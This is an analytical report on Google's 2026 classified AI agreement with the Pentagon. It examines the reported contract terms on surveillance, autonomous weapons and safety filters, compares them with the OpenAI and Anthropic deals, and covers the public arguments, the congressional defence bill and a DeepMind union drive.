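On 27 April, Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to cover classified work rather than signing a separate one, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. According to The Decoder, Google's public-sector division called the deal an extension of a November agreement. The best-known contract between the two sides, worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes, dates from July 2025, so the November agreement may be a later amendment to it or a different deal.

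Neither side has published the text, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full details are classified. Almost everything publicly known about the wording comes from The Information's report, which cited an anonymous source. Other journalists have independently confirmed only the broadest term. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who said the deal allowed "all lawful use". GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises a news report that gives the phrase as "any lawful governmental purpose".

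The rest of the account of the signed deal is probably accurate too. The limits it describes on surveillance and autonomous weapons closely match those Google had been proposing, according to an earlier report in The Information. Google's spokesperson later used similar words on the record.

### What has emerged since April

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Google, but gave almost no detail about the terms. In July Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth asking for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies wording that it had not offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), from her office, reports that she urged Google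 and six of the other companies to publish their contracts themselves.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

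The release contains OpenAI's amendment for classified networks, dated 27 February, but not Google's, which The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce in September. OpenAI's amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Biddle found no such section in the papers about Google or xAI. Google may still have negotiated some oversight, because the missing amendment is the document most likely to contain such terms.

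### The four reported terms

The Information's account, as other outlets quote it, has four main terms:

1. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
2. On two subjects, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such work without appropriate human oversight and control. Autonomous weapons here include the selection of targets.
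3. Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.
4. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The first term covers more than fighting wars. A "government purpose" could include work the Pentagon does for another agency, such as one that enforces immigration law. Other clauses may restrict this, but none has become public. Turner's proposal would have required a customer to tell the company before passing access to an agency not named in the contract.

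The word "lawful" also leaves open which year's law applies. OpenAI maintained that its agreement held the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, even if they later changed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent for the view that "lawful purposes" refers to the law in force when the contract is performed. Google is not reported to have sought such a freeze, so the uses it permits will probably expand or shrink as the law changes. If Congress banned a type of weapon, the Pentagon could no longer use Gemini in it. But the Pentagon wrote many of the existing restrictions itself and can change them at any time, as *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out.

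### "Should not" and "shall not"

In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty, while "should not" normally expresses an expectation or a recommendation. If the Pentagon had promised that it "shall not" use Gemini for mass surveillance and then used it that way, it would be in breach, and Google could use whatever remedies the contract gave it, such as ending the agreement.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that "should not" in Google's clause "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". On his reading, the phrase expresses Google's disapproval of such a use but does not make it a breach of contract. "Is not intended for" adds little. A manufacturer who prints on a ladder that it is not intended for use as scaffolding warns the buyer, and perhaps protects itself in case of an accident, but the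 buyer has promised nothing. The clause might similarly protect Google if someone sued the company over a strike.

Google can counter that the sentence begins with "the parties agree", which makes it more than Google's private opinion, and that a court may occasionally treat "should" as binding if the rest of a document shows that both sides meant it to be. As far as outsiders can tell, the rest of this document suggests that they did not. The Pentagon had also accepted the stronger words "shall not" in its agreement with OpenAI less than two months earlier, so Google either failed to get the same wording or did not ask for it.

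Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, raised a separate problem that would remain even if the clause were binding. According to The Decoder, he said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to stand between the identification of a target and the order to fire. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines "human-on-the-loop" weapons as those that select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can override them. If one officer could call off 20 such drones, the Pentagon could argue that the officer was providing oversight.

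The clause is also ambiguous because it covers surveillance and weapons in one sentence. The words about human oversight come after both, so they may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, Google expresses disapproval only of domestic mass surveillance without enough human oversight, not of the practice itself. Google may not have intended this, and a court could apply the oversight wording only to weapons.

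### The veto and the filters

Hegseth had accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and the third term seems meant to address that complaint. By itself it restricts Google little, because Google could enforce a ban agreed in advance without having any say in operations. The term also covers only lawful decisions, so Google can still object to unlawful ones if it learns of them. But combined with "should not", the term would let officials answer a complaint that Gemini was being used for surveillance by saying that this was a lawful operational decision and that Google had agreed not to interfere.

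The fourth term affects what Gemini will do. Bullock wrote that Google appears to be obliged to remove "any technical safeguards" that stop the Pentagon from pursuing a lawful purpose, and he noted that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. The reported wording is a little milder than his summary, because a duty to "help" with adjustments might leave Google room to refuse a particular change.

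*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) provides some evidence of what the Pentagon wants from such clauses. One of the released papers called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. On either account, the Pentagon asked for the language. Unlike OpenAI, which says it refused, Google reportedly accepted a duty to make adjustments.

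Lawfare observed that much of the reporting on the AI companies' deals describes them as "Other Transaction" agreements. These fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. Instead, the two sides have only the protections and dispute procedure they negotiate, within the limits of federal law. If Google's deal is of this type, there are few standard terms to fall back on where its wording is weak.

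### Directive 3000.09

Google's own clauses restrict little, so the real limits on the Pentagon's use of Gemini come from the law and the Pentagon's internal rules. Warren reminded Hegseth, citing the Congressional Research Service, that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main American rule on them is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

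The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon decides case by case what counts as "appropriate", and Warren asked Hegseth how his department makes that decision. An operator may exercise enough judgement by supervising a weapon, and a commander may do so by deciding where and when to release one that then attacks without any human input, which DiNapoli's article classes as "human-out-of-the-loop".

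Sources disagree on whether Defence Secretary Hegseth has already weakened the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that his January memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. In July, however, Warren quoted the requirement as current policy and asked whether the Pentagon planned to modify it. The directive probably remained in force, but Hegseth had ordered his staff to bring AI policy into line with a memo that put speed first. He can rewrite the directive without permission from Congress.

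Google's clause uses a very similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight and control". If Google and the Pentagon disagreed about what that meant, the Pentagon would probably argue that any weapon that satisfied Directive 3000.09 had appropriate oversight. On that reading, the clause would add nothing to the Pentagon's own policy, and loosening the directive would also loosen the clause.

The laws of war apply whatever the directive requires. Forces must distinguish between combatants and civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules govern what commanders decide and do, and they contain no general ban on letting software choose a target. States also review new weapons for legality before using them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper on software that advises commanders about targets, argues that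 such reviews are not enough and that militaries need to consider legality throughout a system's life. It warns that badly integrated AI could help forces break the law faster than anyone could notice and correct it.

### Surveillance law and purchased data

American surveillance law is stricter than the law on weapons, but it mostly restricts how the government obtains information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get approval from a special court before it taps the communications of people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining detailed records of a phone's past movements from a phone company.

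The Court did not decide in that case whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a broker. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the data to advertisers and other customers. Agencies have treated this data as something they can buy without a warrant, like any other customer. According to Warren, the Pentagon "regularly acquires vast commercial datasets" that contain personal data on American citizens.

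Civil liberties lawyers find this hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, since a bought record can reveal as much about someone's life as one obtained from a phone company. A court may eventually agree, but people have to know about surveillance to challenge it, and those whose phones appear in a purchased file seldom find out. Until a court or Congress decides otherwise, Pentagon lawyers can approve such purchases as lawful.

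Intelligence agencies also obtain Americans' data "incidentally", for example when an American writes to a foreigner under surveillance. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allowed incidental surveillance. Turner had anticipated both routes in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. He counted data as acquired as soon as it entered a system running the company's AI, however an agency defined "collection", and he gave Americans the same protection when the government picked up their data by accident.

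### Profiling a city from purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for a city of 500,000 people. Without a judge's approval for the purchase or the analysis, it asks Gemini to work out where each phone is overnight, which usually gives a home address, and then to score every resident by how often they were near people the office already suspects.

If the legal experts Nolan consulted are right, the purchase and the analysis are probably lawful. The legal objection would be stronger if the office had chosen residents for their religion or political views, because the First Amendment would then apply, but the scoring in this example does not depend on either. The Pentagon could therefore treat the scoring as a lawful government purpose under the first term of Google's agreement.

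The second term is relevant because most people would call the scoring mass surveillance, but it would give Google little help. The reported text does not define "mass surveillance", and officials might say that they were only analysing data they already owned. They could also say that an analyst was supervising the work, or that "should not" is not a prohibition. If Gemini refused to score the residents, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust it.

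OpenAI negotiated better terms for this case when it revised its agreement in early March. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes the revised language, under which OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The parties specified that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which closely fits the purchased records. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

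OpenAI's clause still has weak points. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon might cite to argue that lawful analysis is allowed. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would give officials a defence if they had bought the file for another purpose and the profiles of Americans were a by-product. The clause also refers to "US persons", which in American surveillance law usually means citizens and permanent residents. It might therefore not protect a foreign student living in the city, whereas Turner's draft protected everyone on US soil.

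Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans would very likely have ruled out the scoring, even if the intentions were good. It too might not have covered the foreign student.

### Approving targets in seconds

In the second case, software built on Gemini combines drone video with intercepted messages and proposes 300 targets in an hour. One officer has an average of 12 seconds to approve or reject each target, and missiles then strike the approved ones.

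No law sets a minimum time for such decisions. The officer and the commander remain responsible for the attacks, and if they approved a target that was obviously a school, they could be violating the laws of war. But an investigator would usually establish that only after the strike. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave room for an appropriate level of judgement, and the Pentagon would decide whether twelve seconds was enough. That seems too short to check whether a family lives in a building, though it may be long enough to confirm that a vehicle is a tank.

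ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require a minimum review time, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. It warns that the operator can become a rubber stamp without "at least a few seconds". An officer with 12 seconds might satisfy that rule and still approve targets almost blindly. Turner avoided a fixed number for this reason. His reviewers would have considered the time per decision relative to its complexity, the number of recommendations for each reviewer, and the quality of the information on the screen.

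Google's clause is broader than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon in that it mentions target selection. It therefore covers a program that only draws up the target list. But the officer's approval would probably count as human oversight, especially if Toh is right that the phrase does not require a person at that point. The Pentagon would then not need to rely on the weakness of "should not".

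OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits would probably not prevent this use either. OpenAI's clause covers only models that direct weapons "independently", and here a person makes the final choice. Anthropic's limit, as Human Rights Watch describes it, covered weapons with no human involvement. It did not rule out helping people choose targets. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That use would comply with Anthropic's limit as long as people approved the strikes. Staff who asked Google in February to copy Anthropic's red lines were therefore asking for less protection against hasty targeting than many of them may have realised.

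### The terms beside OpenAI's and Anthropic's

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, before the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes | Whatever its usage policy allowed |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, possibly only if unsupervised | "Shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance of Americans |
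| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight; includes target selection | May not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| Safeguards in the model | Google must help adjust them on request | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Anthropic chose them in training but could not change a deployed model |
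| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not reported | Need a new agreement | Could use Claude |
| What is public | Fragments quoted in the press | Excerpts and a redacted amendment | Limits described in court; a redacted 2025 contract |

Google's terms appear to be weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on surveillance and safeguards. The comparison is closer on weapons. OpenAI's clause is binding, but it only repeats a duty the Pentagon already has under law or policy, so the Pentagon could narrow that duty by changing the policy. Google's clause covers more activities but doesn't bind the Pentagon. Only Anthropic had a prohibition that didn't depend on the Pentagon's own rules.

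Anthropic's original position was not especially unusual for a supplier. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) criticised commentators for treating restrictions on government use as a novel issue. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's contract had no "all lawful use" clause and that such explicit language is atypical in defence contracts, but cautions that outsiders do not know how much of Anthropic's protection was in the contract itself.

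The comparison with OpenAI is also uncertain because OpenAI chose which clauses to publish. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the released papers cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" the labs have described. She was struck by how closely the labs' engineers work with the armed forces. OpenAI's February amendment lets it send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Those engineers might notice a forbidden use, but their main job is to help the military use the system.

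Tillipman (2026), who studies government procurement law, argues that OpenAI's control over its own servers and safety systems may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. If she is right, Google gave up more by agreeing to the clause on filters than by accepting "should not" instead of "shall not". A trained refusal, unlike a written ban, works even where Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Tillipman also thinks the government buys AI without securing adequate transparency and audit rights, a larger failure that people arguing publicly over red lines have missed.

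## The case for the agreement and the replies to it

Google has said little in public to defend the agreement and almost nothing about its terms. Pentagon officials have argued for such agreements at greater length, often while criticising Anthropic.

### What Google and Hassabis said

On Tuesday 28 April, the day after the signing, Kent Walker addressed the staff's concerns in an internal memo. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He also said Google supported a consensus in the field that current AI tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. He did not confirm that Google had signed anything, or explain how anyone would check these limits on a classified network. The memo may be the newsletter item that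 Transformer dated to Monday, since Walker appealed to a "consensus" in both.

Walker's account of the company's history leaves out its withdrawal from Project Maven. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, noted the contrast on X, calling this a "very different response".

Google's spokespeople were more open with the press. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quoted a statement from one that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that supported national security. A spokesperson told Axios that Google remained committed to the "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Engadget quoted another statement, which called access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard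 practices and terms" a responsible way to support national security.

Google was therefore relying heavily on what other companies had done. Its appeal to industry standards is partly circular, because Google helped set the standard by signing, as Turner points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The statements about surveillance and weapons describe what Google thinks should happen, but they do not answer the complaint that its contract fails to require it.

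No reply from Pichai to the April letter has become public. A week after the signing, the anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest Google had come to responding was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not acknowledge the agreement.

Hassabis had given a fuller justification for military work a year earlier, before the letter, in his interview with TIME. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he left in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could assume that democratic values would win. He argued that Google therefore needed to work with governments, which would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", because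 Google had always asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

Turner replies that this is not a principle. In his view, people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it." Hassabis, however, told his biographer that fixing bright lines years ahead is unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". Google's 2018 rule about a technology's "principal purpose" gives his argument some support, because it fits general-purpose models badly.

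But Turner's second objection is harder to meet. Google can weigh benefits against harms only if it knows what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini, but under the agreement it had to make a single judgement, in advance, about every lawful use the Pentagon might think of.

### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon officials argued that suppliers should not decide what an elected government may lawfully do. In March, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Emil Michael had called it undemocratic for Anthropic to seek stricter limits than law and regulation required. Hegseth had written in a February post that "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*).

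The best argument for the agreement is probably democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but the public has no similar power over Google's executives or the 600 employees who wrote to them. Only a few companies make the most capable models. If all of them refused the same lawful use, they would in effect be setting national policy, even if their reasons were good.

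One reply is that a company does not govern anyone by declining to sell something. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor or build its own system, and Turner notes that a government would usually do this when it disliked a supplier's terms. The April letter asked Google to stay out of classified AI work, not to supervise it.

Another reply is that what counts as "lawful" can depend on rules the Pentagon sets for itself. Congress has passed no law on lethal autonomous weapons, and the main rule on them is a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite. Voters also cannot judge uses that are kept secret from them. The democratic argument is strong where Congress has considered a practice and allowed it, but much weaker where only the Pentagon's own lawyers have approved it.

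The Pentagon's second, practical argument was that it should not rely too heavily on one AI provider. Claude had been the first model of its kind on classified networks, and the dispute with Anthropic showed officials how much they depended on it. "That doesn't work for the Department of War," Michael said in March of having one primary provider. He also thought the models had different strengths, with Claude especially good at coding, xAI's model at "real-time content", and Gemini benefiting from Google's control of YouTube. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also warned against "overreliance on one vendor", according to Business Today (2026). He said AI tools were already saving "thousands of man-hours" every week.

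On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight companies would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The department wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier that is too difficult to replace.

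The department cited GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, as evidence that military staff wanted such tools. It said that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, and that it had cut many tasks "from months to days". These figures show that the platform is popular and perhaps useful, but they come from unclassified work, which the April letter did not oppose.

The announcement also left some details open. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still working them out. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it would pay.

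The Pentagon's reasonable wish for several suppliers does not explain why all of them had to accept the same standard. If its worry was that one company might withdraw or object, a second supplier would have protected it even if each company had kept some limits of its own. Having eight suppliers also made Google's participation less important. Michael acknowledged a further motive in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), where he called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the conflict with Anthropic, with the biggest technology companies declaring their support for the armed forces "for all lawful use cases".

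### If rivals will supply it anyway

OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google signed. Nolan wrote that Google could cite this in its defence, since the military would have had AI on its classified networks whatever Google did. Turner partly agrees, accepting that the Pentagon would have rejected his own terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models.

The Pentagon's experience with Claude is some evidence of how much a refusal matters. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected "minimal disruption" from losing Claude because the department was already adopting alternatives. Stanley was less optimistic, saying in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran. In late April, two months after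 the break, Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using them.

Replacing a model takes time once people have built their work around it. This is less relevant to Google, because the Pentagon was not yet relying on Gemini for classified work. A refusal in April would have denied the Pentagon an additional model, and perhaps a better one for some tasks, but it would probably not have stopped any particular operation.

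Turner thinks a refusal would have had a larger effect on the industry. Anthropic was taking a stand alone, and he believes a company as large as Google could have encouraged others to resist by joining it. Michael's "counterstatement" remark gives this some support, because he valued the agreements partly as a show of unity, which would have been less impressive without Google. But OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and nothing suggests that they would have reopened their agreements to join Google.

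That a rival would do the same work also does not settle whether Google should do it. Many of the signatories wanted to avoid taking part in a wrong, even if it would happen without them. Turner considers a defence of people who signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and stayed at Google, that failing to prohibit such weapons is different from supporting them, and rejects it. The contract leaves these people uncertain about how the military will use their work, he writes, "but a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He is right that chosen ignorance is a poor excuse, but someone who works on Gemini's ability to translate is only distantly connected to the use of a missile.

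### A seat at the table

Hassabis wanted protections that did not depend on trusting Google. He tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he then decided to put the same energy into building trust inside the company. He thought that being "at the table", as *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes him, would let him help settle safety questions as they arose. He doubted that a formal board would do any better, since it "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

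Turner agrees that a board might fail, but he argues that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, because the executive owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and sees himself as part of the company. Turner also questions what Hassabis's seat produced, since Google's terms were close to the worst Turner had thought possible and contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected.

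Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind scientist who had said he was ashamed to work there, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Kirsch traces the problem to DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google. By his account, the ethics board promised at the time met once, informally, in 2015, and the company then effectively abandoned it. He lists the 2018 exclusions, their removal in 2025 and the Pentagon contract as later steps, and calls the contract "the litmus test" of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust.

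It is hard to judge from outside how much influence people inside Google had. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and says he knew of one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal. Google also left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, so people inside the company could sometimes influence a decision, at least before Google gave the Pentagon general permission for classified work.

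Google's influence over the Pentagon is separate from its employees' influence over Google. A supplier that stays involved can explain what its model does badly and argue for better safeguards. OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance within days of signing its agreement, although it was under heavy public criticism at the time. There is no sign yet that Google has obtained anything similar. The Next Web lists the stages of Google's return to military work since 2022. At each stage, the Pentagon gained wider use of Google's products, but Google did not publicly gain any new say over how the Pentagon used them.

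### Working with democracies

Hassabis's argument about a dangerous world is a good reason for Google to help democratic armed forces. The Pentagon similarly claimed in its May announcement that American leadership in AI was "indispensable to national security". The critics quoted in the press object to the agreement's terms, and few of them dispute these claims.

Turner calls the choice between helping the Pentagon and abandoning democracy a false one. He argues that even if authoritarian states would prevail unless the United States adopted autonomous weapons, Google could still have written rules about which uses it would support and supplied only those. It already provided Gemini for unclassified tasks and could have continued doing so while refusing classified AI work. If the government had somehow forced Google to sign, the company could have lobbied Congress for legal safeguards.

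This reply has two problems. The Pentagon was not offering selective terms in April 2026, so in practice Google could only accept or walk away. Turner's assumption also works against him. If autonomous weapons would decide whether democracies survived, a framework that kept Google's AI out of them would withhold what mattered most, and he would have to rely on another company to supply it. His reply works much better against the weaker claim Hassabis actually made, that Google needed to work with governments.

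That claim is not enough to justify Google's agreement. A company can believe that democracies need advanced AI and also think that a democracy should not profile its own citizens in bulk. Someone who wants to defend democratic values has a particular reason to object to such profiling.

### The risk of retaliation

Nolan reported another possible defence, that refusing could have exposed Google to serious legal and business risks. Google has not said publicly that it signed out of fear, but others have suggested it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, was asked in April 2025 why the company had dropped its promise on weapons. He said he had no inside information but speculated that it feared being "ill-treated by the current administration".

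Refusing the Pentagon carried a real risk, as its treatment of Anthropic had shown. Google had far more government business to lose than Anthropic did, and it also had antitrust cases to fight. A commenter on Turner's essay asked what Google would achieve by antagonising Trump, apart from losing money and good people, and thought a company might do better to agree and then quietly not comply.

Turner answered that Google had promised to adjust its safeguards on request, and that he couldn't think of a senior executive who would organise such resistance. The tactic would also be dishonest, and if the Pentagon discovered it, that would confirm everything officials had alleged about Anthropic.

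His main reply on retaliation, which he had also given Google's lawyers, is that giving in leaves the threat in place. Some later events also suggest that objecting was less risky for Google than it may have feared. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and was still among the eight companies the Pentagon announced in May, so public disagreement alone did not disqualify a company. Google had left the drone contest without visible punishment, though the reason it gave the Pentagon was a lack of resources. But Anthropic was penalized for refusing the any-lawful-use standard, which neither Microsoft nor Google had done.

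Fear of retaliation is an understandable reason for signing the agreement. Anthropic survived, and Google is much larger, but Google's managers could not have known in April how the lawsuits would go, and the courts were still divided at the end of the year. Google could hardly give this reason in public, and it is hard to reconcile with Walker's claim that the company worked with the military "proudly".

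### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Some people on each side could accept limits set by Congress. Such limits would meet Michael's objection that companies were making rules nobody had voted for, and a company would not lose business by respecting them, because they would bind every supplier. Turner designed his framework to allow for such laws. If Congress passed substantial legislation on targeting or profiling, Google's chief scientist and the review body could retire the matching standard. Turner described Congress as "a potted plant in the corner" and had little hope that it would act.

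Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any relevant legislation when Google signed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that congressional attention had not matched the military's growing dependence on privately built AI, although more offices had been in touch in recent weeks. He wanted more transparency about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing of systems before the military used them. Advocates placed their hopes in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises its spending.

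Several bills followed in June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one on 2 June that would have banned the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin made separate proposals, as did Mark Kelly together with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. On 8 June Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons introduced the bill that had the most effect. The committee's Republican majority included much of that bill's language, along with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, in the draft defence act that the committee finished on 10 June.

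The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the resulting draft, which would put into law the Pentagon's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process for autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

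Kelly's amendment would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

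Unlike Google's contract, these rules would set limits that Hegseth could not change without Congress, and any use that broke them would fall outside the "lawful" purposes Google agreed to. An investigator could also use the targeting records to check whether an officer had approved 300 strikes in an hour without looking at them. But the rules as described set no minimum time for a decision, and officials would still argue about which level of judgement was "appropriate". Testing is also a weak point, because the draft gives the work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

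The Arms Control Association found the Senate draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it might not stop the Pentagon from buying a city's location records and using Gemini to score the residents.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version, while the Senate's had cleared only its committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits.

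Congress had not enacted the bill by 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new draft for the House committee's chair, Mike Rogers, to introduce, is dated that day. It is unclear whether the final law will include the Senate committee's rules on AI.

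## Resignations and the union drive, May to December 2026

On 5 May 2026, eight days after Google signed the Pentagon agreement, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at Google DeepMind in Britain had voted to seek recognition. A recognised union bargains with the employer on behalf of a group of staff. Pichai was free to ignore the April letter, but British law can force an employer to recognise a union that its staff have backed in a ballot.

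### The vote and the demands

The union said that 98% had backed the bid. Only CWU members at DeepMind could be counted in that figure, because no one else took part, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union gave no turnout, so 98% could mean 49 votes out of 50 or 490 out of 500. People who have already joined a union are also much more likely than their colleagues to want it recognised. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what most of the London office thought. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff as a whole, although headlines suggested otherwise.

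The members belonged to United Tech and Allied Workers, the CWU's branch for technology staff. They asked DeepMind to recognise the CWU jointly with Unite, another British union.

Military work was the main public reason for the drive, but the two unions had also been trying to organise Google's British staff over other matters. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and complaints about pay and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists a joint application by the same unions concerning Google UK Limited. As of May 2026, neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union, DeepMind's spokesperson told Nolan. Some DeepMind employees may have supported the new bid mainly because they were worried about their jobs.

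The organisers demanded that Google stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and that it restore the promise on weapons and surveillance it had dropped in February 2025. They also demanded an independent body to oversee ethics, and a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds.

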